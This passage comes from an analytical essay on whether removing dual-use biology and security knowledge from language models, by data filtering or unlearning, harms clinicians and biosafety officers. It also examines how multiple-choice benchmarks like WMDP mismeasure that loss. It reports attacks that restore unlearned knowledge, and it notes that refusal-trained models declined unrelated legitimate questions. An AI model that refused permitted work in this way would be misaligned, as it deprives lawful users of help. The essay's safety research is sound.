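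The result also depends on what counts as neighbouring knowledge. Maiwald and colleagues treat all viral proteins as the target, including those that vaccine and drug developers study. In their largest model, filtering lowered the correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations by 0.12 on average across 31 viral datasets, and by 0.34 for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. The unfiltered models had predicted retroviruses better than any other family. The experiment counts this drop as a success, although an HIV researcher would see it as a serious loss.

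### Keeping the knowledge in removable parameters

The approach Anthropic pointed to doesn't discard any documents. During training, the developer steers dual-use knowledge into a small set of parameters, then deletes those parameters from the version for general release. Gradient routing, a technique of this kind, may also handle mislabelled text better because, as Rathi and Radford explain, the model could in principle learn which unlabelled material belongs with the labelled examples.

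The same tendency could damage adjacent knowledge. If the removable parameters pick up knowledge from unlabelled text about dangerous pathogens, they may also pick up harmless virology that resembles it, and deleting them would remove both. A developer could check this fairly easily by testing the model with and without those parameters on the same questions about diagnosis, containment or malware analysis. The intact version would be a much better baseline than another company's model, although it may still differ from a model trained in the ordinary way.

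Finer filters, better retain sets and removable parameters all help preserve harmless knowledge near the target. They can't help with a fact that attackers and defenders both need, such as how long a viral vector persists in a patient, because even with a precise method, a developer has to either keep the fact or remove it.

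## Choosing an answer compared with producing one

Premise 4 is that picking the right answer from a list measures knowledge as the model would use it in free answers. WMDP and MMLU both depend on this premise, since the model only has to rank four letters. A clinician who asks about a patient doesn't give the model four answers to choose from. In most published comparisons, altered models do worse at producing answers than at choosing them, so steady multiple-choice scores tend to understate the loss to lawful users.

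### Recognition, elimination and recall

Take a harmless question: which organ makes insulin? An evaluator can put it to a model in three ways.

- **Four-choice:** the model gets the question with four options, say the liver, the pancreas, the spleen and the lungs.
- **Cloze:** the model never gets the options together. The evaluator attaches each answer to the question in turn and calculates how probable the model finds its text.
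- **Open:** the model gets only the question and has to write an answer.

Only the open version requires recall. A model can answer the four-choice version by recognition, because the word "pancreas" may trigger a link to insulin that the model would not have found unprompted. It can also answer by elimination if it knows what livers, spleens and lungs do, even if it knows nothing about the pancreas.

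Cloze scoring makes elimination much harder. Since long answers would otherwise lose out simply for having more tokens, evaluators usually average over the tokens. For an answer a with m tokens:

score(a) = (1/m) · Σ log P(aᵢ | question, a₁ … aᵢ₋₁)

The answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. This is still easier than answering an open question. Suppose the correct answer is the pancreas, and a model gives it a probability of 12%, each of the other three organs on the list less than 5%, and the thyroid, which isn't on the list, 30%. The model gets the point because the pancreas is the most probable answer on the list, but it would write "the thyroid" if it had to write its most probable answer.

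### Points for guessing

O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer on WMDP-Bio scores 46%, which is equivalent to knowing 28% of the answers and guessing the rest. This strategy requires no knowledge of biology, yet their unfiltered model scored only 52.8%.

O'Brien and colleagues then gave three larger models (Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout and OLMo 2 32B) the options without the questions. The models scored between 50% and 55%. Llama 3.3's training data reportedly ends before WMDP came out, so that model probably hadn't memorised the test. All three guessed the same 405 questions correctly, and the researchers removed these, leaving a guess-resistant set of 868.

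Subtracting the 405 questions from each model's total shows that the three models would still get between 27% and 34% of the 868 guess-resistant questions right without reading them.

The 405 discarded questions still measure some knowledge. The strong filter lowered the score on them from 73.3% to 49.1%. Filtering the training data can't change which option is longest, so much of the original score must have come from knowledge of biology, either of the answer itself or of what a plausible answer looks like.

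MMLU has a milder version of the problem. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to choose among the options without seeing the question, and it scored 39%. In principle, then, a model could forget a subject completely and still score well above the 25% expected from chance. They add that a model doesn't necessarily use cues in the options when it also sees the question, so the 39% doesn't measure how much of an ordinary MMLU score comes from guessing.

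Guessing also complicates the results for unlearned models. If RMU had removed only Zephyr-7B's knowledge of virology, the model could still have scored 46% on WMDP-Bio by picking the longest answer. It scored 31.2%. Either Zephyr never relied on answer length, or unlearning disrupted that strategy along with the knowledge.

A score that recovers after an attack may partly reflect better guessing, such as picking the longest answer. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) looks at 28 WMDP cybersecurity questions after an attack on an unlearned model. The attack raised accuracy on 21 of them. The right answer was the longest in 11 of those 21 (52%), compared with one of the other seven (14%). With so few questions, the difference could easily be chance.

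### One filter, two estimates

For their second test, O'Brien and colleagues used cloze scoring. They excluded 197 questions that make sense only with the options in view, such as those with "both A and C" as an answer, leaving 1,076. The two formats lead to very different conclusions about what the same filters removed.

| | Guess-resistant four-choice | Cloze |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered model | 42.97% | 36.34% |
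| Strong filter | 35.37% | 24.44% |
| Weak filter | 33.99% | 26.77% |
| Measured knowledge lost, strong filter | 42% | all |
| Measured knowledge lost, weak filter | 50% | 84% |

The last two rows correct for guessing. The strong filter removed about two fifths of the hazardous knowledge that the unfiltered model showed on the four-choice test, and all of what it showed on the cloze test. With 1,076 questions, though, the cloze result has a margin of error of about 2.6 points, so nearly a fifth of that knowledge could remain.

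Which filter appears to have removed more depends on the format, and so does the comparison between filtering and circuit breaking. Circuit breaking lowered the four-choice score slightly more than filtering did, but filtering lowered the cloze score slightly more.

Neither format measures exactly how much a model knows. A model can score points on the four-choice test with only faint knowledge, or through whatever guessing the 868 questions still allow. Cloze scoring can miss knowledge, because a model may know the answer but would word it differently. The two question sets also overlap only partly, which may explain some of the gap in scores.

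Unaltered models show a similar gap. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 72.4% on the whole of WMDP-Bio and 46.3% on the cloze set, or 63% and 28% after correction for guessing. Tulu-3 8B scored lower than Llama on the full test (69.6%) but higher on the cloze set (49.8%), so the choice of format can also reverse a ranking.

Any estimate of professional loss therefore depends on the test format. If a filter damaged a biosafety officer's subject as much as it damaged hazardous biology, a developer could honestly report that two fifths of the knowledge had gone, or all of it. In practice developers would report neither, because the retention check covers other subjects. O'Brien and colleagues used MMLU only in its usual four-choice form, so they have no cloze result for ordinary biology or medicine, where a hidden loss to lawful users would appear.

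The same ambiguity affects attempts to find out whether unlearned knowledge is gone. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) compares two ways of reading a model's answer to a WMDP-Bio question, by the most probable letter or by the most probable answer text. Further training aimed at the letters returned an unlearned model to its original accuracy, but similar training aimed at the text restored much less. A developer who checked only the letters would conclude that the model had regained its knowledge of biology.

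### Written answers after unlearning

Ko and colleagues' test of an unlearned Zephyr-7B was one case of multiple choice missing a loss in written answers.

Fan, Wang and colleagues compared choosing and writing answers more systematically in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2027). They applied 12 unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested the resulting models on WMDP. On one question, the original model correctly chose B, while the versions treated with NPO and RMU both chose D, so a test that scores only the letter would score them the same. When the models had to write an answer, the NPO version kept repeating a meaningless fragment, and the RMU version wrote "it is not the way it is added by someone".

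The model's internal scores for the four letters help explain this. NPO lowered all four to similarly low values, so the model chose D almost by chance. RMU left the scores nearer their original levels but changed their order.

To see whether the example was typical, Fan and colleagues used a separate language model to check whether the correct answer followed from each model's response.

| Model | WMDP accuracy, four-choice | Written answers containing the correct answer |
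|---|---|---|
| Original | not in the same table | 70% |
| RMU | 27% | 16% |
| NPO | 28% | 2% |

NPO and RMU look equally effective when the model chooses an answer but quite different when it writes one. However, the prompt for written answers apparently still included the options, since the original model's reply to the example question begins with the letter B. If so, the test measures whether a model can write an answer rather than whether it can recall one, and RMU's 16% is no better than a model would score by restating an option at random.

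For lawful users, the results on other tasks matter more. Fan and colleagues measured how well the models followed instructions and solved school-level maths problems, both of which require writing. The NPO model did much worse on these than the RMU model. Multiple choice also showed a difference, with MMLU accuracy of 46% after NPO and 60% after RMU in one of their tables, although they report elsewhere that the two kept comparable multiple-choice ability. DPO, which trains a model to prefer refusing questions about the forget set, is a better example of what multiple choice can miss. The DPO model followed instructions and solved maths problems about as well as the original model, but a developer choosing by MMLU would have had no reason to pick DPO, because it had no clear advantage there over methods like NPO.

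Neither writing task tests biology or security, so both measure general damage. Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, come closer to a suitable retention check. They made a model unlearn facts about 200 famous people, such as Stephen King's year of birth, then tested it on both those facts and others it was meant to keep. Their fill-in-the-blank and multiple-choice questions cover the same knowledge and differ only in format. They measured the average probability the model gave to the right answer.

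| Model and method | Fall on facts to keep, fill-in-the-blank | Fall on facts to keep, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, gradient ascent | 21% | 8% |
| Llama 3, NPO | 21% | 7% |
| Llama 3, refusal training | 29% | 5% |
| Llama 3, DPO | 20% | 1% |
| Mistral, gradient ascent | 16% | 1% |
| Mistral, NPO | 32% | 1% |
| Mistral, refusal training | 35% | 12% |
| Mistral, DPO | 29% | 11% |

These are relative falls. In all eight cases, the loss was larger when the model had to supply the answer. Part of the gap is an artefact, because a model without the relevant knowledge still gives the right letter a probability of about a quarter, assuming four options. Subtracting that quarter narrows the gap, but the fill-in-the-blank loss remains larger in every case.

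Some of the loss may be refusal instead of missing knowledge. After refusal training, the models sometimes declined questions unrelated to the removed facts, and Llama's probability of correctly answering direct questions about facts to keep fell by 48%. Gradient ascent and NPO don't teach a model to refuse, so their four rows are better evidence of lost knowledge. On general benchmarks, refusal training and DPO barely changed MMLU scores but clearly lowered scores on TriviaQA, where models write their own answers.

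Facts about celebrities differ greatly from laboratory containment, so the gap may not be the same size there. But its direction is consistent, and it counts against premise 4. A virologist could get noticeably worse written answers from a model whose multiple-choice score on virology had hardly changed.

### When the user supplies the document

Besides being multiple-choice, WMDP and MMLU are closed-book tests, whereas professionals often have the relevant manual or paper in front of them. Whether a model can make up for lost knowledge by reading that document depends on how the developer removed the knowledge.

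Suppose that, in the earlier example of the biosafety officer, pasting in a containment manual also helps with the unaltered model, raising success at reviewing experiments from 80% to 90%.

| | Success without the manual | Success with the manual | Officer's loss with the manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered model | 80% | 90% | – |
| Altered model that can use the manual | 50% | 75% | 15 points |
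| Altered model that can't use it | 50% | 50% | 40 points |

The closed-book loss is 30 points in both cases, but the real loss is 15 points for an officer whose model can use the manual and 40 points for an officer whose model can't.

In the open-book tests by O'Brien and colleagues, filtered models matched the second row and models altered by circuit breaking matched the third. The test probably makes the filtered models look slightly better than they are. O'Brien and colleagues asked for questions that a nonexpert would find trivial with the abstract at hand, so a model needed little background to answer. Helping an officer compare a long methods section with a containment standard takes more background, and a filtered model may lack some of the concepts needed to understand such a text.

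Circuit breaking isn't the only unlearning method with this problem. Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2025), in *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, tested six others on two models that had learned, and then unlearned, facts about fictitious authors. Each question came with the fact needed to answer it. On Gemma-2B-IT, the smaller model, unlearning reduced performance by 15.5% to 100%. RMU, gradient ascent and a variant of gradient ascent brought it close to zero. One RMU answer consisted of the syllable "den" repeated, although the prompt contained the full answer.

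RMU was also the strongest method overall by the usual measures, which test whether a model loses the targeted knowledge and keeps its performance on other facts. Someone who read only those results would have chosen the method that left users worst off when they supplied their own documents.

Peng and colleagues largely repaired this by adding a third term to the unlearning objective, which rewards the model for answering as the original model would when the prompt contains the removed fact. On a scale from 0 to 1, RMU's score with the fact supplied rose from below 0.05 to 0.99 on Gemma and 0.97 on Qwen3-8B. When the models had no document to work from, those trained with the three repaired methods still forgot roughly as much as before.

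They had private and copyrighted material in mind, which a user may legitimately paste into a prompt. A developer removing hazardous knowledge might not want the repair, because attackers can paste in papers too. O'Brien and colleagues count the model's inability to use such passages as an advantage of circuit breaking. They also concede that someone who can search for a document could read it without the model's help. That is a good argument for experts, but a weaker one for a novice who can find a virology paper but not understand it. The protection is also fragile, since none of their models withstood an attacker who combined further training with a supplied passage.

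### The case for multiple choice

Developers have good reasons to keep using the multiple-choice format. Scoring is automatic and inexpensive, other laboratories can repeat it exactly, and developers can compare their scores with thousands of published results. The format also works on base models, which have only been pretrained and tend to continue a text instead of answering a question. The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained had no formal instruction tuning, so grading their free answers would partly have measured how well they could hold a conversation.

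They also checked whether filtered models scored lower only because those models had less practice with multiple-choice questions. They trained the baseline and a filtered model on almost 99,000 more documents in that format. Both gained about two points on the guess-resistant set, and the gap between them stayed the same. This is good evidence that the filtered model's lower score reflected missing knowledge.

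Multiple choice is useful for a hazard score because it can detect knowledge that a model no longer produces when asked directly. When Ye and colleagues trained Llama 3 to refuse questions about certain people, its probability of answering correctly fell by 58% on direct questions but by only 6% on multiple-choice questions. The model still had the knowledge, and the easier format exposed it. In a retention check, the easier format is a fault because it makes an altered model look more useful than it is.

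Until recently, most subjects had no practical alternative to multiple choice, because human grading was slow and expensive and language models were unreliable graders. Chandak and colleagues argue that this has changed. In their method, answer matching, the model being tested writes a free answer and a second model checks whether it means the same as a reference answer. The second model only has to recognise a paraphrase, which doesn't require knowledge of the subject.

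They tested this on hard maths problems, where a program can check free answers reliably. They measured agreement with the program on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Multiple-choice scoring reached only 0.26, mostly because it gave credit for problems the model couldn't solve unaided. Answer matching reached 0.97, even with a small matching model of 1.7 billion parameters. On two sets of harder questions, including some in science, answer matching agreed with human graders about as well as they agreed with one another. It changed the rankings of several models and cost no more than multiple choice.

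Answer matching needs questions with one clear answer, so evaluators have to rewrite or drop those that depend on the options. O'Brien and colleagues removed 197 questions from WMDP-Bio, about 15%, which gives a rough idea of how many would be lost, though open questions would probably need stricter selection than cloze questions. Evaluators could convert MMLU's biology and medical questions in the same way and test a model on them before and after removing dual-use knowledge. They would first have to show a base model a few worked examples to get it to write an answer.

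## What test scores predict about clinical and biosafety work

Premise 5 links a model's knowledge to success at work. To test it directly, researchers would have clinicians or biosafety officers do the same tasks with a model before and after a developer removed dual-use knowledge from it. A search found no such study, though one may exist. The evidence that follows comes from models that still have this knowledge, so it can only show how closely test scores track performance at work in general.

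In medicine, test scores loosely predict how much a model helps people. In some of the studies that show this, people got little help from the intact model, so clinicians may not lose much when a developer removes knowledge from it.

### Where clinicians need dual-use knowledge

Most clinicians will never see a case of anthrax, plague or tularaemia, but they have to be ready for one. Inhaled anthrax begins much like flu, so a clinician has to suspect it before a test can confirm it. People who have breathed in the spores but aren't yet ill need to start antibiotics quickly and take them for weeks. A doctor who suspects tularaemia has to warn the hospital laboratory before sending a sample, because staff who grow the bacteria on an open bench can catch the disease. Clinical guidelines name the same organisms as papers on weapons, so a filter that removes the papers could easily discard the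 guidelines too.

MMLU can test very little of this. None of its 57 subjects is devoted to bacterial infections, toxicology or emergency preparedness. The virology questions don't help because all three diseases are bacterial, and some researchers leave virology out of the retention check anyway. Professional medicine is the most likely subject to include a relevant question. Its 272 questions resemble those in the US medical licensing exam and cover all of medicine. If ten of them concerned rare agents, which is probably an overestimate, a model that went from knowing all ten answers to guessing would get 7.5 fewer right on average. Its score would fall by 2.8 points on professional medicine and by 0.05 points on MMLU.

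An exam question about anthrax would also be easier than the real task, because anthrax would be one of the options. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) separates three things a medical model may have to do: recall a guideline, apply evidence to an explicit clinical question, and bring up the right evidence from a patient's data when nobody has asked about it. Recognising a rare agent is the last kind of task. (The benchmark can't show exactly how much harder that is, because its three levels cover different clinical content.)

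### From exam questions to realistic cases

Small changes to exam questions can lower a model's score a lot. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 100 questions from MedQA, a set based on medical licensing exams, and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice for 68 of them. Six models answered those 68 questions in both forms, and their accuracy was 8.8 to 38.2 percentage points lower on the changed versions. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 92.6% to 83.8%, while another model with the same original score fell to 58.8%.

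Bedi and colleagues conclude that the models rely partly on familiar answer patterns. A less damning explanation is that "none of the others" is a harder format for anyone, and they didn't test doctors on it. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025, and the two built for step-by-step reasoning held up best. But under either explanation, the results are a problem for premise 5. Two models that tied on the exam differed by 25 points after one option changed, so the exam score alone is a poor guide to how they would perform with an unusual patient.

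Exams also leave out much of clinical practice. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) lists some of the missing skills, such as taking a history, examining the patient and making decisions with incomplete information. Researchers have responded with tests built from conversations and cases.

HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 health conversations, is the best known of these. Physicians wrote a list of criteria for each conversation, and each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. As Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) explain in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, the score for one reply is

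score = (points for all criteria met) / (sum of the positive points available)

with anything below 0 counted as 0. One of their examples is a haemophilia patient with a joint bleed that won't stop and falling blood pressure. The criteria give 10 points for telling the user early on to call for help, take away 10 for failing to do so, and give 7 for mentioning fluids and 8 for a specific dose of clotting factor. The model being tested recommended fluids and clotting factor, but gave no dose and never said to call for help. On these four criteria it earns −10 + 7 = −3 points out of 25, so its score is 0. It knew some of the right treatment, and an exam question on that treatment might well have given it full marks.

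Ravichandran and colleagues report that Synduct's medical assistant scored 95.4% on questions from the US licensing exam and 0.68 out of 1 on HealthBench Hard, a subset of 1,000 difficult conversations. The gap is hard to interpret because OpenAI chose the subset for its difficulty and the two scales measure different things. The researchers also work for Synduct, which sells the assistant. The scores they quote for OpenAI's models are more informative, because GPT-5 (0.46) outscored its successors GPT-5.1 (0.40) and GPT-5.2 (0.42) on HealthBench Hard.

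In April 2026 OpenAI released a harder successor, HealthBench Professional, which covers consultations, documentation and medical research. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 on its own and 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, a workspace that can search medical literature. Physicians with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7. OpenAI built and ran the test, so the comparison with doctors needs independent confirmation. The 11-point gap between the two GPT-5.4 scores matters more for premise 5, because the same model gives clinicians noticeably different help depending on the software around it, and neither MMLU nor WMDP includes that software. Search could also replace some removed knowledge, if the model can still use what it finds.

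*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) used 620 questions that physicians had asked OpenEvidence, a medical search tool. Physicians compared answers from four AI systems without knowing which system had written each one. When two physicians rated the same pair of answers, they agreed only about three quarters of the time, so a moderate loss of quality would be hard to detect even with expert judges. Real questions also come mostly from everyday practice, so a sample of 620 will contain few, if any, about rare agents.

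The most useful of the new tests for judging the removal of knowledge, *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026), counts what a model leaves out. It uses 100 real cases in which a primary-care doctor wrote to a specialist for advice, plus 1,000 variants with altered details. Specialists rated more than 4,000 possible actions by how much good or harm each would do. Depending on the model, following its advice carried a potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, compared with 37% for doing nothing.

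More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, in which the model failed to recommend something the patient needed. Multiple-choice tests hide omissions, which are also the kind of error one would expect after dual-use knowledge is removed. A model that has lost its knowledge of tularaemia may give sensible advice about pneumonia but never mention warning the laboratory, and the doctor would see nothing wrong with the answer.

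### From the model's answer to the clinician's decision

Much can then be lost when a person has to use the model's answer. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) re-analyses a randomised trial by Andrew Bean and other researchers, in which members of the public made medical decisions with a language model's help. Working alone from a complete description written by doctors, the models named the right condition in 95% of cases and chose the right next step, such as self-care or hospital, in 56%. People using the models did so in 34% and 44% of cases, no better than people without a model.

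Raman and colleagues broke the 61-point fall in naming the condition into parts by making the test more realistic one step at a time.

| Setting | Right condition | Fall from the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, description written by doctors | 95% | – |
| Model alone, description written by patients | 83% | 12 points |
| Model in a back-and-forth conversation | 64% | 19 points |
| Decision made by the person using the model | 34% | 30 points |

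Better tests could measure the first 31 points of the drop, because evaluators can collect patients' own words and conversations. The last 30 points depend on what people do with the answer, which no test of the model alone can measure. Raman and colleagues offer this breakdown as an illustration from one trial, and the split between the first two falls depends on the order of the steps.

Doctors describe symptoms far better than patients do, but they still scored lower with a model's help than the model did alone. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual references, and the other half had only the references. Graders who didn't know which group a physician was in marked the reasoning as well as the diagnosis. The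 median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

This is bad news for premise 5, since the model's own score said almost nothing about how well doctors did with it. But it also supports the conclusion that clinicians lose little. Let s₀ and s₁ again be the success rates with the unaltered and altered models, and let sₙ be the success rate with no model at all. As long as the altered model is no worse than having none,

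s₀ − s₁ ≤ s₀ − sₙ

so a user can't lose more than the unaltered model was adding. In this trial it added an estimated 2 points, with a 95% interval from −4 to 8. On cases like these, then, even removing all of GPT-4's medical knowledge might have cost the physicians only a couple of points. The condition can fail if an altered model gives confident wrong answers and doctors believe them.

One reason not to extend this comfort to dual-use knowledge today is that newer studies find larger benefits from AI, so there is more to lose. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a trial with 92 physicians, those who used GPT-4 scored higher on open-ended questions about treatment and follow-up. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises meta-analyses from 2026, which find that assisted clinicians do better on average at several diagnostic tasks, though the effects vary a lot and the risk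 of bias is substantial. In a randomised study by Wu and colleagues, 101 generalist physicians each handled six of the consultation cases, and they did better when they could use GPT-5.4 or any tool they liked than with conventional resources alone. Even so, they often left out the model's good suggestions and scored below many of the AI systems working alone.

The other reason is that Goh and colleagues deliberately excluded exceedingly rare cases, where a doctor has the most to gain from a model. The nearest evidence comes from a small study of blood diseases, *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, in which 28 physicians at four levels of experience each attempted five cases three times. At first the less experienced doctors did significantly worse than the blood specialists. After they saw the model's list of candidate diagnoses, the difference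 disappeared, and a third attempt brought no significant further gain. The paper concludes that the benefit came mainly from the list itself. A second look at the case may explain part of the improvement, and the study was of blood diseases, not biological weapons. But if the same is true of rare infections, a junior doctor in a small hospital gets most of the model's value from seeing one unfamiliar name on a list, and removing knowledge of that organism from the model could remove its name from the list.

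*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports that the format of a model's advice had a large effect on how accurately physicians read radiology cases. Physicians given the standard format were 5 points more accurate than those without advice, and physicians given a list of possible diagnoses were 2.5 points more accurate, but neither gain was statistically clear.

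The measured benefit of a model can also depend on who judges it. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) studied health workers at two clinics in Nigeria. Academic reviewers who read the treatment plans preferred those written with a model's help. Physicians at the clinics saw little or no improvement in diagnosis or treatment, and laboratory tests gave mixed results. Anyone who measured only the reviewers' opinions would have reported a benefit that the patients may not have received.

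### A biosafety officer reviews a protocol

Biosafety officers advise laboratories on how to handle dangerous organisms. In the United States, their standard reference is *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the National Institutes of Health publish. The World Health Organization publishes a *Laboratory Biosafety Manual* for use worldwide. Both manuals start with an assessment of what could go wrong in the planned work, how likely it is, and how bad it would be. The officer then helps set the level of containment, checks that the laboratory's method of inactivating an organism works, and prepares for spills and injuries. Many officers also help review dual-use research.

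In an ordinary request, a cancer laboratory asks to use a lentiviral vector, a disabled virus usually derived from HIV, to put a cancer-promoting human gene into human cells in a dish. It then wants to inactivate the virus in some samples and send them to a sequencing facility in another building. The table sorts the officer's questions about this request by WMDP's published topics and MMLU's subject names. Reading every question in the two tests might change an entry or two.

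| Question for the officer | Would WMDP count the knowledge as hazardous? | Would MMLU test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Could the vector regain the ability to replicate? | Probably, under viral vectors | Only general virology |
| What could the inserted gene do in a worker's body? | No | Only general genetics |
| Which containment level and equipment does the work need? | No | No |
| Does the treatment inactivate the virus in these samples? | Partly, under assays for live virus | No |
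| What should a worker do after a needle-stick injury? | No | Perhaps HIV treatment in general |
| Could the results help someone make a virus more dangerous? | Yes, under enhanced pathogens | No |

A developer who lowers a model's WMDP score is likely to weaken it on replication, assays and the dual-use question. MMLU would show, at most, the loss of some general virology. Neither test covers containment levels, so if a filter discarded documents on containment because they name dangerous viruses, both scores could come out as the developer hoped and the officer would still get worse advice.

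The dual-use question is the most awkward because a biosafety officer can't answer it without knowing what makes a virus more dangerous, and developers want to remove that knowledge from AI models.

Much of the rest depends on judgement about a particular laboratory. The officer has to find out whether the laboratory has tested its own inactivation method on this kind of sample. A model can't provide that information, however much virology it was trained on, but it can remind the officer to ask. As with the physicians, the knowledge helps mostly by adding an item to a list that would otherwise have omitted it.

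### Tests of laboratory knowledge

Two newer tests come closer to this work than MMLU does. One is *LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024), which has 765 multiple-choice questions on laboratory safety and 404 scenarios with open questions. In the scenarios, a model has to identify hazards or predict the consequences of an unsafe action. The paper reports results for 19 models.

| Test | Best model | Score |
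|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, text only | GPT-4o | 86.55% |
| Open scenarios, predicting consequences | DeepSeek-R1 | 85.85% |
| Open scenarios, identifying hazards | GPT-4o-mini | 67.85% |

Identifying hazards is one of the first steps of a risk assessment, and the models did worst at it. In one scenario, students heat flammable solvents in open containers. GPT-4o listed the danger of fire several times but missed the burns from hot containers and the effects of breathing the vapour. The models averaged 70% on the most common hazards in a scenario but 53% on mistakes in how people operated the equipment.

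The 87% is the share of questions answered correctly, while the 68% is the share of expected hazards that a model mentioned, so the difference between them isn't the size of the error in premise 5. These models are also old by now, and current ones would probably do better on both measures.

The rankings are more informative, and they partly support the multiple-choice test. GPT-4o-mini beat the larger GPT-4o at identifying hazards, although GPT-4o led on multiple choice. Zhou and colleagues suspected that the smaller model included more of the expected hazards because it wrote longer lists. When they told every model to name exactly three, five or ten hazards, GPT-4o did better. So multiple choice had ranked the two models correctly on knowledge, and scoring unrestricted lists had favored longer ones. A busy safety officer might still find the longer list more useful, or might find it a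 nuisance.

LabSafety Bench covers laboratories up to biosafety level 3, the second-highest level, and draws its biology material from a 2003 WHO publication. It tests general safety but not the review of dual-use research. Even so, it would be a better check than MMLU of whether a model has retained the knowledge biosafety officers need.

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is closer to a virologist's daily work. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, it covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting failed experiments, and excludes explicitly hazardous material. Virology experts wrote and reviewed its 279 questions. A biosafety officer who checks a laboratory's inactivation data needs much of the same practical knowledge.

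But 172 of the VCT questions include images. Evaluators who use only text, as Beam's developers did, are left with 107 questions, and for a model scoring around 50%, the unpaired margin of error for a change in score is about ±13 points. Beam's developers also use VCT to measure knowledge that could be risky, so they treat a high score as a reason for caution, while a virologist with a failed experiment would treat it as a reason to use the model. A developer who has just removed virology knowledge would probably report a lower VCT score as a success, as with WMDP, so the test can't also be used to check that the model has kept what virologists need.

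### What happened in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of whether such knowledge helps people do laboratory work. The researchers chose models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI based on their results on VCT and similar benchmarks, and ran them without their usual safety classifiers. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use either these models and the internet or the internet alone. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, with no protocols and nobody to teach them.

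Together, the tasks resembled the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence, but the product was a harmless viral vector. To complete the core tasks, participants had to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce the vector. Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) and five of the 76 without them (6.6%) completed all three, a difference well within what chance could produce.

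The models seemed to help with some steps. In cell culture, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with models got further at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial had too few successes to determine whether the models helped overall. Before it began, specialists and practised forecasters expected 27% of people with models and 12% of the others to complete the core sequence.

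Models that did very well on virology questions made little clear difference to what novices could produce. Hong and colleagues conclude that benchmark scores may overestimate practical help. Participants had trouble getting correct DNA sequences and reagents from the models, and 40% of those with models never uploaded a picture. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to learn by watching.

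These results apply only partly to biosafety officers. Hong and colleagues point out that experts can ask precise questions, notice wrong answers and fit good suggestions into work they already understand, while a novice may not know what to ask next. An officer's job also consists largely of reading, judging and writing, and a text-based model can help more with those tasks than with lab work. Officers may therefore gain more from an intact model than the novices did, and lose more if dual-use knowledge is removed. The trial included no officers, so it doesn't show how much more.

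It also compared people with and without models, and no knowledge had been removed from the models. By the inequality above, a novice who gained little from the models could have lost only a little if a developer had first removed the models' virology knowledge. This is relevant to how much removal would hinder a novice attacker, but not to how much an expert would lose. So the finding that makes WMDP look like a weak guide to danger is not evidence that professionals would lose little.

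### Why a correlation between models doesn't settle it

Defenders of benchmarks reasonably reply that models with higher scores may still be more useful at work, even though no test reproduces a job. If so, an unchanged score would be good evidence that a model is as useful as before.

The first part has some support. *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026) compared evaluators' ratings of how capable six models seemed at clinical reasoning with the models' accuracy on DiagnosisArena, a test based on real clinical cases. Ratings rose with accuracy, and a smooth curve through the six points explained 97% of the variation. With only six points, though, a flexible curve will fit almost anything closely. The ratings are also impressions of capability, and reviewers in the Nigerian study were impressed by plans that made little difference at the clinic. DiagnosisArena isn't a multiple-choice exam either. Still,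 a very weak model is unlikely to help doctors as much as a very strong one, and a hospital choosing between two ordinary models has good reason to look at their scores.

The second part is the problem because it takes a pattern seen across different models and applies it to a change within one model. Suppose someone tested four ordinary models, measured how often a biosafety officer succeeds with each, and then removed dual-use knowledge from the best one. The figures are invented, with the officer's 17-point loss taken from the earlier example.

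| Model | General score | Officer's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 50% |
| B | 70% | 60% |
| C | 80% | 70% |
| D | 90% | 80% |
| D after the removal | 89% | 63% |

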